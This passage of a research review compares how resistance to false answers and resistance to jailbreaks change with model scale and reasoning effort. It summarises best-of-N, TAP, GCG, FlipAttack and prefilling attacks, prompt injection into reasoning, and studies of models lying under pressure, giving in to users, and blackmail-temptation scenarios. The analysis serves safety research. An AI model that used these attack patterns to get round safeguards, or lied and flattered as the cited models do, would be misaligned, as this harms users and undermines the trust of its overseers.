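In both pairs, *a* is nearly the same and *b* is lower for the larger model. If the Beta account is right, the larger models have more requests that are almost impossible to break, so their advantage should grow with the number of attempts. According to the fitted curves, matching 250 attempts on GPT-4o mini takes about 4 times as many on GPT-4o, and matching 1,000 takes about 5.5 times as many. But this pattern comes from two pairs of models of unknown size and relies on a law that may only be approximate.

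Biroli's results for Qwen2.5, whose model sizes are public, show the same pattern. His fitted values imply a *p* of 4.6% for the 3-billion-parameter chat model and 1.2% for the 7-billion one on a typical request. The figures are 2.7% and 0.2% for requests one standard deviation harder, and 8% and 7% for requests one standard deviation easier. Nearly all of the larger model's advantage is on the harder requests, so an attacker who would accept any of the easy ones gains about as much from either model.

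These figures have a serious weakness. In most of his experiments, Biroli varied the requests by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. He adjusted the amount of noise for each model to keep success rates in a similar range, so the difference between the two models may partly reflect that adjustment. The figures also depend on the main judge, which was usually wrong when it flagged a response.

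Model size has the opposite effect on the curve when the repeated task is solving problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the same law to Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, *a* fell from 8.03 to 4.11 and *b* rose from 0.194 to 0.370. The larger models solved more problems on the first attempt and gained more from extra attempts. However, these results don't measure factual robustness, which depends on a model's worst answer rather than its best.

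### The worst answer among many rewordings

The formula also applies to factual answers, if one wrong answer counts as a break. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 99.5% of its possible wordings. If an attacker tries 100 wordings at random, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 39%, and with 1,000 wordings it is 99%. The same model would therefore have 99.5% accuracy on an ordinary benchmark and a 99% attack success rate in a best-of-N test with 1,000 wordings.

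Real questions differ in difficulty, as harmful requests do, so the rate for a whole set of facts would rise more slowly. A model might almost never get the capital of Australia wrong but often get an obscure date wrong. The long-run result would again depend on how many facts have an error rate close to zero, which average accuracy does not show.

Existing tests try few wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording changed individual results much more than average accuracy. They turned off random word choice so that only the wording could change the answer. GPT-3.5's grade changed with the wording on 31% of the TruthfulQA questions, and the highest share for any model and benchmark was 47%. In some of the disagreements on factual questions, a model declined to answer one version, which is not a falsehood.

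On TruthfulQA, rewording raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points in the four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.8 points in the 14-billion model and 3.9 points in the 32-billion model. The larger models may have been more familiar with the published wording, but the study did not test this, and the changes are small for a sample of 511 questions.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly as first worded but gets wrong when they are paraphrased. This is close to factual robustness as defined here. The paper treats these failures as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but does not use it consistently.

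Cao and colleagues provide the clearest record of how the worst score changes with the number of phrasings, although they tested everyday requests rather than factual questions. The worst score for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 29.2 with one phrasing to 21.0 with two, 15.4 with four and 11.2 with eight. They stopped at eleven phrasings and concluded that the scores soon level off.

The declines get smaller in points but not in proportion, since each doubling of the number of phrasings removed about 27% of the remaining score. The worst score therefore roughly follows a power law, with an exponent near 0.46. If this pattern continued, the worst score among 1,000 phrasings would be about 1. That extrapolates far beyond the data, but eleven phrasings were clearly not enough to find the model's worst case.

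No study appears to have asked each factual question in hundreds or thousands of wordings and recorded the worst answer. Cai's attack on factual answers allowed eight attempts and used persuasion instead of neutral rewording, while attacks on refusals have used up to 10,000 attempts. Without testing factual answers that heavily, nobody can say whether they hold up better than refusals under equal pressure, or whether the difference changes with model size.

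The two results would mean different things in practice. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one success, but someone who wants a true answer can ask several times and take the most common one. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, the most common answer was usually about as accurate as the answer to the original wording. The worst of 1,000 answers matters mainly when an adversary chooses the wording that another person or program will use.

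A matched test need not be very expensive. Researchers could take several sizes from one model family, select factual questions that every size answers correctly and harmful requests that every size refuses, and apply the same random changes to both sets about 100 times. They would have to separate false answers from failures to read the altered text, and check flagged responses by hand. From the number of failures on each item, they could estimate the spread of *p* for facts and for refusals, and see whether *p* is lower in larger models on all items or only on those that were already hard to break.

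## Whether longer reasoning protects facts and refusals equally

Comparing one model at different reasoning lengths avoids many confounds of comparing model sizes, such as differences in training data and safety training. One confound remains because longer reasoning usually raises accuracy before any attack, which gives the model more correct answers to lose. These gains shrink as reasoning gets longer, and *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) warns that very long reasoning may lower accuracy on some problems.

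### OpenAI's results by task

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and mathematics problems | A chosen wrong number | Success fell, often toward zero |
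| Questions answered from a web page | A fixed word planted in the page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Internal rules with a clear meaning | A response that breaks the rule | Success fell |
| Harmful requests, published jailbreaks | A harmful response | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests, human attackers | A policy violation | Attackers needed about twice as many attempts |
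| Harmful requests, adaptive automated attacker | A harmful response | Little change |
| Altered images | A wrong label | Some improvement, but many attacks still worked |

In the mathematics tests, the model had instructions to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker tried to make the model respond with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. For many-shot prompts of any fixed length, the attacker's success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned more. When the goal was seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

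These problems have one right answer, but the tests measure factual robustness only loosely. The attacker mostly tried to make the model obey a planted instruction, not to persuade it of a falsehood. A wrong answer counted as a successful attack only if it matched the attacker's target.

The results for harmful requests depended on the attack. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 requests and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. On this measure, more reasoning helped substantially. More reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that could revise each request up to 25 times. This attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level.

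Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to 4%.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One attack succeeded more often by making o1-mini reason less, though o1-preview was more resistant. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Requesting more reasoning can help on average, even though unusually long reasoning in a particular case is a bad sign.

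### Clear and ambiguous rules

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the exceptions among harmful requests to ambiguous rules. They call a rule clear if there is a simple way to tell whether a response breaks it. Policies on harmful requests are often unclear, since even human graders disagree about when general information becomes harmful help. The automated attacker exploited this ambiguity by removing the harmful purpose from a request, so that the model could answer within its policy while the grader still counted the response as harmful. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who may apply the law better with more time but cannot fix a badly written law.

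If this explanation is right, some of the attacks recorded as successful were not, and the flat results are weak evidence on whether reasoning protects refusals. But the explanation rests partly on responses that the researchers examined after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to classify the rules as clear or ambiguous before the attacks, then grade each response against the policy the model had learned.

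The results fit a division between clear and ambiguous rules better than one between facts and safety. More reasoning helped on OpenAI's internal rule-following test, which concerns safety, possibly because its rules were clear. But clarity cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning also helped against published jailbreaks and human attackers, where the policies were ambiguous. The advantage of clear rules may come partly from the prompt, which stated the rule in many of the clear tasks, whereas for harmful requests the models had to rely on policies learned in training.

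### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens, stopping a model when it reached its budget and prompting it to continue if it finished early.

All three of their tests concerned safety or security, but only two had a clear rule in the prompt. In one, the model had to ignore instructions planted in a document, and QwQ-32B's success rate rose from about 35% to 75% as the reasoning budget increased. In the other, the model had to protect a secret, and QwQ-32B's success rate rose from about 60% to 80%. The third test measured refusals of harmful requests, which hardly changed, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% at every budget. This pattern again supports the distinction between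 clear and ambiguous rules, but the harmful requests came without a jailbreak, so the third result concerns ordinary refusals rather than safety robustness.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning text instead of the final answer. As the budget grew, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning unaffected by the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

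Part of this reversal comes from how safety is measured. Each extra token is another chance to reveal something unsafe, so the repeated-sampling formula applies. If the risk is 0.01% per token, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Unsafe material stays in the text however long it gets, so the decline does not mean that longer reasoning made the final answers worse.

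The harm from an attack that affects only the reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. A planted instruction may do no harm there, but secrets or dangerous instructions revealed in the reasoning are useful to anyone who can read it. Hiding the reasoning does not remove every risk, because a model may use outside tools while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe tool use fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

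### Robustness before reasoning

Ambiguity does not easily explain the image results, because a picture of a beetle has a correct label. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that images altered to mislead other models fooled OpenAI's vision model 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level. They propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that cannot recognize what is in an altered image has little to reason about, and adversarial training can correct this failure of recognition.

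The researchers tested three related vision models with increasing amounts of adversarial training. The prompt told each model to follow the text if the text and image conflicted, and the researchers repeated the correct description up to five times as a crude way to add computation. Going from no instruction to five repetitions raised the number of search steps needed to break the least robust model from 6.2 to 7.4, and the number needed to break the most robust model from 25.4 to 63.2.

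A test of step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered images gave less decisive results. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% in the least robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% in the middle one and from 62.0% to 73.0% in the most robust. McDonald and colleagues report a benefit only for the two more robust models, because the smallest gain was not significant at their 1% threshold. But with only 200 images, gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points are not clearly different.

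### Wrong answers in newer models

Results on medical questions fit neither explanation well. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false statement supporting a wrong option to each question. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Reasoning levels | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None and medium | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low and medium | 42.6% | 39.9% |
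| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low and high | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal and medium | 37.5% | 54.0% |

These questions have accepted answers, yet more reasoning made both Gemini models less robust. Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate at the lower reasoning setting, and its rate rose the most with more reasoning, so initial robustness does not predict which models benefit here. Its accuracy without an attack rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the share of all questions it would still answer correctly under attack fell from about 44% to 36%.

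A Gemini model wrote the false statements, but that probably doesn't explain why they misled Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Zhou and colleagues used statements written by GPT-5.4 instead, the attack success rate hardly changed (63.0%, compared with 63.8%). A more likely reason is that reasoning alone cannot expose an invented medical guideline. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could search the web and verify sources, the rate on the hardest set of questions fell from 81.5% to 16.1%.

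Reasoning helped much more where the model could check the claim itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles and had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer for three turns. On puzzles where refuting that answer took at least four clues, Claude Sonnet 5 ended up agreeing with the user in 19.2% of conversations without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%, but both rates fell to zero at maximum reasoning.

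Most of this gain probably came from solving more puzzles rather than from keeping correct answers more often. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% of these puzzles at the first attempt without reasoning and 98.1% with it. Across the eight models tested without reasoning, the user's answer prevailed in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles the model could reliably solve, compared with 35.5% for puzzles it could not. Only the 3.5% reflects a loss of factual robustness, and it was already too low for reasoning to reduce it much.

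The drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is also smaller than it looks, because at maximum reasoning the model exceeded its token limit on 14 items, mostly the largest problems. In conversations it completed at both settings, the drop was 7.8 points.

The same study included personal choices, which have no correct answer. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preferred choice less often (25.2% instead of 44.2%), but GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed (89.6% instead of 91.0%). Comparisons between separate reasoning and non-reasoning models are less informative, because their training differs too. In one such comparison, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models gave in to users 17.3% of the time and non-reasoning models 21.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

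### Refusals in newer models

Whether a model refuses a harmful request may be largely settled before it starts reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier given a model's internal state at the first reasoning token was 76% to 88% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse, compared with 50% for guessing.

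Prediction alone doesn't show that later reasoning has no effect, so the researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final responses from each. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the responses to a given request nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Forcing the models to reason longer did not change this.

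More reasoning can still help when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning increased refusals when models had to infer a harmful purpose from a long text, partly because the models recognized the purpose more often.

### Answers and refusals under the same budgets

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviors in the same models, with no reasoning and with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. The table gives the share of logic questions answered correctly, with and without irrelevant text in the prompt, and the share of harmful requests refused, with and without three published jailbreaks.

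| Test | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, 4,096 tokens | GLM-4.6, no reasoning | GLM-4.6, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 57.9% | 69.8% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Logic questions with irrelevant text | 53.7% | 58.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Plain harmful requests | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
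| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

With reasoning, both models answered more of the altered logic questions correctly but refused fewer of the jailbreaks. Qwen3-8B's gain in correct answers came from greater ability, and its answers also became less robust. Irrelevant text lowered its accuracy by 7% of the original score without reasoning and by 17% with reasoning. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern on competition mathematics problems wrapped in nested scenarios. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the wrapped problems from 28.8% to 32.9%, but the relative loss from wrapping grew from 9% to 33%.

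GLM-4.6 comes closer to showing a real difference between facts and refusals. Irrelevant text barely affected its answers at either reasoning setting, while its refusals under FlipAttack fell by almost 25 points. But its near-perfect scores suggest that the logic test was too easy to reveal a weakness. The jailbreaks were also designed to overcome refusals, while the irrelevant text was not designed to produce wrong answers, so the larger drop in refusals may only reflect a stronger attack.

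## Studies that measure both on the same models

Tests of one or two models, such as the comparison of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6 above, can't show how truthfulness and safety change as models improve. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for trends across 26 chat models, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to Mixtral 8x22B. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, because a developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model.

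They gave each model 12 ordinary tests of language, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is a model's rescaled result on test *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that test, then

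capability score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>12</sub>

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, this is

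ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / [*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 100% means that the two rankings are the same, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. A higher score always means a safer model. The researchers also calculated correlations with training compute for the 21 models that had usable estimates.

| Test | What the model should do | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
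|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| ANLI | Judge whether one text follows from another | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Classify altered text | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Classify text altered by stronger attacks | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse | −31.4% | −15.2% |
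| TAP, a tree search by an attacker model | Refuse | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG suffixes | Refuse | −28.4% | −9.2% |

The signs of the correlations suggest that more capable models are more truthful and less safe, but the jailbreak correlations are weak. With 26 models, a correlation must be beyond about ±39% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only TAP's is. The last column is closer to scale in the strict sense, and none of its three jailbreak correlations is significant. Rank correlations also don't measure how much safety changes.

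The truthfulness result depends on the test format. When the chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation between capability and the share of true answers was only 32.8%. The correlation between capability and the share of answers that were both true and informative was 72.9%.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The distinction between static tests and adaptive attacks fits the results about as well as the distinction between facts and safety. All four tests that correlate positively with capability are static. ANLI uses examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, much weaker language models from before 2020, and the attacks in AdvGLUE targeted the same two models. The attacks in AdvGLUE++ targeted chat models from 2023. The correlation with capability falls from 81.5% on ANLI to 65.5% on AdvGLUE and 45.8% on AdvGLUE++, so capability seems to help less against attacks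 designed for more recent models.

AdvGLUE may hardly measure robustness. Scores on its altered questions had a 65.5% correlation with capability, but scores on the original questions had a 61.7% correlation, so the 65.5% probably reflects how well models do the task in general.

A model's performance on a task can correlate less with its capability when an adversary is added. On a test of following simple rules, the correlation was 41.6% for basic cases, 23.5% when users made unrelated requests, and 16.1% when users tried to trick the model into breaking a rule.

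Image classifiers provide another comparison, because the correct label stays the same in both tests. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with robustness on a fixed set of confusing photographs, but −41.8% with robustness to an attack that adjusted each image to fool the particular model. The second figure, however, comes from adversarially trained models, including many versions of a single network trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, which could explain the negative correlation.

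Ren and colleagues attacked the language models with 1,405 fixed jailbreak templates and with TAP and GCG prompts taken from attacks on other models. These attacks were therefore less adaptive than TAP and GCG usually are. The sycophancy test is also static, yet it has the most negative correlation in the table. Extra knowledge does not help a model pass either the sycophancy test or the jailbreak tests. The researchers similarly distinguish ethical knowledge from behavior, but warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

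Like Wei and colleagues' survey questions, the questions in the sycophancy test are about opinions, so the result doesn't show that more capable models give up correct answers more often.

### The sign of the jailbreak correlations

Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often against more capable targets, whereas *Safetywashing* found that they succeed somewhat more often. Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless cite *Safetywashing* as agreeing with them, and describe its result as a negative correlation between capability and jailbreaking success. However, the jailbreak score in *Safetywashing* is the share of attacks that fail, as a footnote and a table caption both specify. Capability was therefore positively correlated with attack success, at 31.4% for human-written jailbreaks, 42.8% for TAP and 28.4% for GCG.

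Results for models with only pretraining support this reading. The table gives the correlations between capability and the share of harmful requests that failed.

| Models | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | −18.2% | −31.4% | −42.8% | −28.4% |
| Pretrained only | −65.5% | −79.2% | −78.7% | −61.5% |

A model with only pretraining has no safety training to overcome, so many attacks on it probably fail because it can't write a coherent response. Better models should write incoherent responses less often, which would produce the strong negative correlations in the bottom row. The opposite reading would mean that better models had learned to avoid harmful text without any safety training.

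The same capability floor probably affects the chat models, four of which have 4 billion parameters or fewer. The jailbreak correlations also include requests that a model would have granted without an attack. Part of the apparent loss of robustness may therefore be an increased ability to comply.

Differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, and with those instructions the targets rarely complied with plain requests. They also used attackers that adapted to each target, and they tested newer and more capable models. Their fitted curve left out four early Llama models, all of which are among the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*.

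The other study's results may reflect which developers had the most capable open models in early 2024. Two Mixtral models ranked first and fourth in capability, and Panfilov and colleagues mention the smaller one as an example of minimal safety tuning. Suppose one developer has three small models that an attack breaks 10%, 8% and 6% of the time as size increases. Another has three larger models with weaker safety training, which the attack breaks 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. Robustness improves with size within each developer's models, but the correlation between size and robustness across all six is −54%.

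Both trends could also be real. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work on a different jailbreak, which found that weak models often failed to produce harmful responses, while highly capable models refused more consistently. Attack success would then rise with capability among weak models and fall among strong ones.

### Belief and statement under pressure

Models can also state falsehoods that they would reject if asked directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its beliefs, defined as the answers it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

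Their test has 1,500 scenarios, each concerning a claim that can be checked. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the claim is a simple true-or-false one. They then give it a prompt in which the truth conflicts with another goal, such as protecting a company's reputation in a press statement. If *B* is the belief, *S* is the statement under pressure and *T* is the truth, the two scores are

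accuracy = share of scenarios in which *B* = *T*

honesty = 1 − share of scenarios in which *S* contradicts *B*

Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). GPT-4o could often identify its own lies. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether its statement had been true, its answers matched their classification of the statement 83.6% of the time.

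However, a small model can get a high honesty score by having few beliefs, because evasive answers and missing beliefs do not count as lies. The last column of this table, calculated from the published results, excludes both cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest statements | Lies | Lies as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
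| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40.0% | 21.8% | 23.5% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.0% | 18.8% | 23.5% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 73.8% | 27.1% | 43.5% | 62% |
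| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 56% |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model lied in only 15.4% of scenarios, but it had no clear belief or gave no clear statement in more than two thirds of them. It lied in about half of the remaining cases, which is roughly the rate that random statements would produce on true-or-false claims. This share rose to 68% in the largest Qwen2.5 model, so missing beliefs explain only part of the trend in that family. In Llama, the share fell again at 405 billion parameters.

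Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that the negative correlation with compute weakened when they excluded scenarios in which a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted any lie as a failure. Over ten runs, the share of scenarios with a lie rose from 15.4% to 41.1% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but only from 49.2% to 61.9% for the largest. A single run per scenario therefore makes the small model look more reliable than it is.

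The researchers avoided prompts that offered new evidence, because these might change the model's belief, so a lie in this test is a case of compliance rather than persuasion. The belief also doesn't have to be correct. For both reasons, a lie here is not quite a failure of factual robustness, so the results are compatible with the finding by Seo and colleagues that larger models give in to wrong opinions less often.

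The scores probably miss some deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models often lie about something other than the claim being scored. The paper says this matters less for comparisons between models, but that assumes the error is similar for all of them, which may not be true across a wide range of sizes.

### Newer models and larger samples

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the same test to 18 models, including several newer ones. Its honesty score counts only cases with a clear belief and a clear statement, which removes the advantage of having few beliefs. Honesty showed no consistent trend with size. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 60.1% at 7 billion parameters to 48.1% at 72 billion. In Llama 3.1, it was 56.2% at both 8 and 70 billion parameters and 70.6% at 405 billion.

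Differences between developers were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar accuracy, at 85.4% and 84.5%, but their honesty scores were 93.5% and 48.7%. Claude Sonnet 4's predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 74.2%, with reasoning turned off in both Claude models.

Results from 2026 show that the low honesty scores of many large models in early 2025 were not an unavoidable result of scale. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, compared with around 45% for the report's own model. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini both scored high.

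The negative jailbreak correlations have not persisted in newer models either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 harmful requests inside three published jailbreak templates and measured capability with two academic tests. The correlation between capability and resistance was 8% among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 34% in an expanded set of 41. This difference could be due to chance. The study used only fixed templates, so these models may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

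Results differed for another kind of safety, how models behaved in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and good behavior was −44% among the first 21 models, but only −16% when the set grew to 40. For both kinds of safety, the correlation within a single developer's models was positive for some developers and negative for others. Differences between developers explained more than half of the variation in jailbreak rankings that remained after adjusting for capability.

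Wang, Han and colleagues also show that a small sample can easily suggest a trade-off. In an early comparison of seven models, scores on two safety tests for AI agents had a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, either positive or negative.

The largest comparison of truthfulness and refusals, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), found almost no relationship between them. It analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation in their scores. One factor, based mainly on TruthfulQA and a set of questions that models should decline, represented truthfulness. Another represented how strictly a model refuses, and the correlation between the two was 0.01. Strictness includes a tendency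 to refuse harmless requests, however, so a strict model may still give in under attack.

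## Why the two might scale differently

The measurements so far don't show a steady gap between facts and refusals, but there is a theoretical case for expecting one. It has three premises:

1. Many mutually consistent texts support a typical fact, so a false answer clashes with much else that the model knows.
2. A refusal rests on a thinner layer of later training.
3. Greater scale strengthens the support for facts more than the support for refusals.

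If all three hold, factual robustness should improve faster than safety robustness as models grow.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument adapts an older claim about the goals of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from such systems, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that "reality hits back" when a system has a wrong belief, because the belief leads to bad predictions and training corrects it. Nothing comparable, he argues, corrects a goal that leads to good behavior in training and bad behavior elsewhere. He concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions will. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that this will happen at a "sharp left turn", when AI systems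 begin to work well far outside the conditions of their training.

The August 2026 essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* illustrates the difference. Suppose training leaves a model with a habit of expecting the answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. If the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the result will conflict with other calculations, and the model can trace the error. If training instead leaves the model with a desire to make people dependent on it, the model may notice the desire, but no failed calculation will show that it is a mistake.

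Commenters on *Will capabilities generalise more* disagreed about this asymmetry. One objected that developers also train models on people's preferences, so training penalizes bad behavior as well as bad predictions. Another replied that the penalty comes from a score that only approximates what people want, and that a model could raise its score by deceiving its raters. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite view to Yudkowsky, partly because judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. But it concedes that a learned model of human preferences may still have the kind of adversarial weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

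These essays mostly concern what an AI will pursue in new situations, not whether it refuses a disguised request. The logarithm example also assumes that the model can use its answer and see what goes wrong. A chatbot that answers one question and stops gets no such feedback, so consistency protects its answer only if the model checks it against what it already knows.

### Whether consistency protects facts

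In the study by Wan and colleagues, forged evidence became much more persuasive after a model removed the evidence's conflicts with known facts, which fits the idea that consistency protects facts. This protection should be weaker for an obscure date, which few texts mention, and for a fact that contradicts a popular misconception, which many texts repeat. If consistency matters, a fact with many connections to other facts should be harder to dislodge than an isolated one, even if the model was equally confident of both at the start.

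A model can also represent a fact well internally and still give the wrong answer. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice TruthfulQA in three ways. It scored the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, asked the model how truthful each answer was, and read a truth signal from the model's internal activity.

| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Internal signal |
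|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55–59% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50–54% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 66–70% |

The largest model had the best internal signal and was much better than the smallest at rating answers, but its most probable answers were no more accurate. Scale improved the model's knowledge but not the answers it was inclined to give. TruthfulQA is an extreme case because it focuses on popular falsehoods, but the premise holds only if consistent knowledge protects the answer itself.

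Zou and colleagues could also make a model lie about a well-known fact. The model normally named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain, but when they shifted its internal activity away from honesty, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. The large amount of consistent text about Everest in its training data did not prevent this.

### How thin refusal training is

The best evidence that refusal training is thin comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters, with the versions that had only been through pretraining. Both models read harmful answers one token at a time, and the researchers measured how much their predictions differed at each position:

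*D* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*<sub>safe</sub>(*t*) × ln[*P*<sub>safe</sub>(*t*) / *P*<sub>base</sub>(*t*)]

The sum covers every possible next token *t*, and *D* is zero when the two models make the same predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, *D* is about 2.65.

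In both families, *D* was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. When the response already began with part of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues call this pattern "shallow safety alignment".

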